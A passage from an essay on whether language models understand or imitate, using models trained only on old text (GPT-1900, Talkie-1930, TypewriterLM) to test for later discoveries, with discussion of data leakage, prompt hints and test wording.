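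This suggests splitting the test into stages, because failing to invent the assumptions is different from failing to work out what follows from them. Einstein was stuck on the second task for two years. In 1913, he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak.

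Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried easier versions with a model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), citing an article in *Nature*, reports that he described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, which helped lead to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it did not develop the idea. Most of its answers sounded like physics of the period but failed to connect the observations.

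That is how an imitator would behave, but so would a model that is too weak. Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested it in *A Language Model from 1913*, and it scored 36.7% on the easier of two sets of grade-school science questions, not far above the 25% or so expected from guessing. A model that did so poorly on grade-school science was unlikely to discover quantum physics.

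The one promising answer is also hard to interpret. Hla knew which observations had overturned the old physics and chose them for the prompts, so he could have given away part of the answer, as Clever Hans's questioners did. One version of the model, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was also trained with reinforcement learning specifically to explain why 19th-century physics fails on such evidence.

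#### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin is a useful control. If both models fail a task, it may be too hard for any model of that size, but if only Talkie fails, the cause must be its training data.

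Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. Some of the remaining gap probably comes from poor scans. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to about 70%.

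In one test, the researchers asked models of various sizes, some trained on old text and others on modern text, to write programs in Python, a language created decades after 1930. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though the larger old-text models did slightly better than the smaller ones. The old-text models' correct answers were all single lines or small changes to an example. When given a function that encoded a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

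Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that copied the example with small random changes could also succeed. If it made the correct change in 2% of attempts, it would have an 87% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts. A better test would use problems where the inverse takes several coordinated changes, and count only the first attempt.

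#### Keeping the future out

An old-text test depends on keeping text from after the cutoff out of the training data, which has been difficult for every model so far. Asked about 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president and listed some of his legislation. It also had some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when libraries record wrong dates or when new editions of old books add introductions and footnotes. Modern transcription software sometimes even inserts modern facts. Hla's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which belongs to a separate series meant to exclude text from after 1900, acknowledges that the standard version of GPT-1900 included some.

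Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cutoff, and traced how some later information got into its training data. The model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 because a library catalog had dated long-running journals by their first volume. Luo and colleagues also asked several models trained on old text about historical events. By a lenient standard, Talkie could describe 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and the chat version of TypewriterLM 0.6%.

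Those figures are low partly because the models recall little from any period. By the same standard, TypewriterLM could describe only 20.3% of events from *before* its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, its training text may cover about 3% of later events. A single physics textbook in that leaked text would spoil the relativity test.

Modern influences can also enter during post-training. Levine and colleagues drew their first examples for Talkie from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like a modern web article. To avoid such effects, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from an old source passage, plus a few common function words. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that even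 the program that cuts text into tokens can leak later information, because one built from later text may give a compact token to a term that only became common after the model's cutoff date.

Models' scores also depend on how a test is worded. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The score of TypewriterLM, a model trained on old text, rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. They meant to keep the questions equally difficult, so much of the modern model's lead seems to depend on familiar language.

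For now, the larger problem is the limited amount of historical text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Today's leading models are far more capable, so even a 1911 model with no later text in its training data would provide little evidence about what they understand.

### What each side predicts

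The tests are most useful together, because a shortcut that passes one will often fail another.

| Test | If the model only imitates | If it understands | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar exam | Passes | Passes | Leaked questions |
| Problem written after training | Fails unless it resembles known problems | Usually passes | Similar problems in training |
| Unfamiliar game | Falls back on known games or random moves | Finds the rules in about as few actions as people | Practice on similar games; lost memory |
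| Explaining, using and judging one rule | Contradicts itself in ways people rarely do | Agrees with itself, apart from slips | Tasks that people also find hard |
| Familiar task with a changed rule | Errors lean toward the old answer | Adapts to the new rule | Extra difficulty; the pull of common text |
| Change to an internal representation | Answer stays the same or changes erratically | Answer changes as the representation implies | Several methods at work at once |
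| Later discovery from old texts | Repeats the ideas of the period | Occasionally takes a step beyond them | Leaks, hints and weak models |
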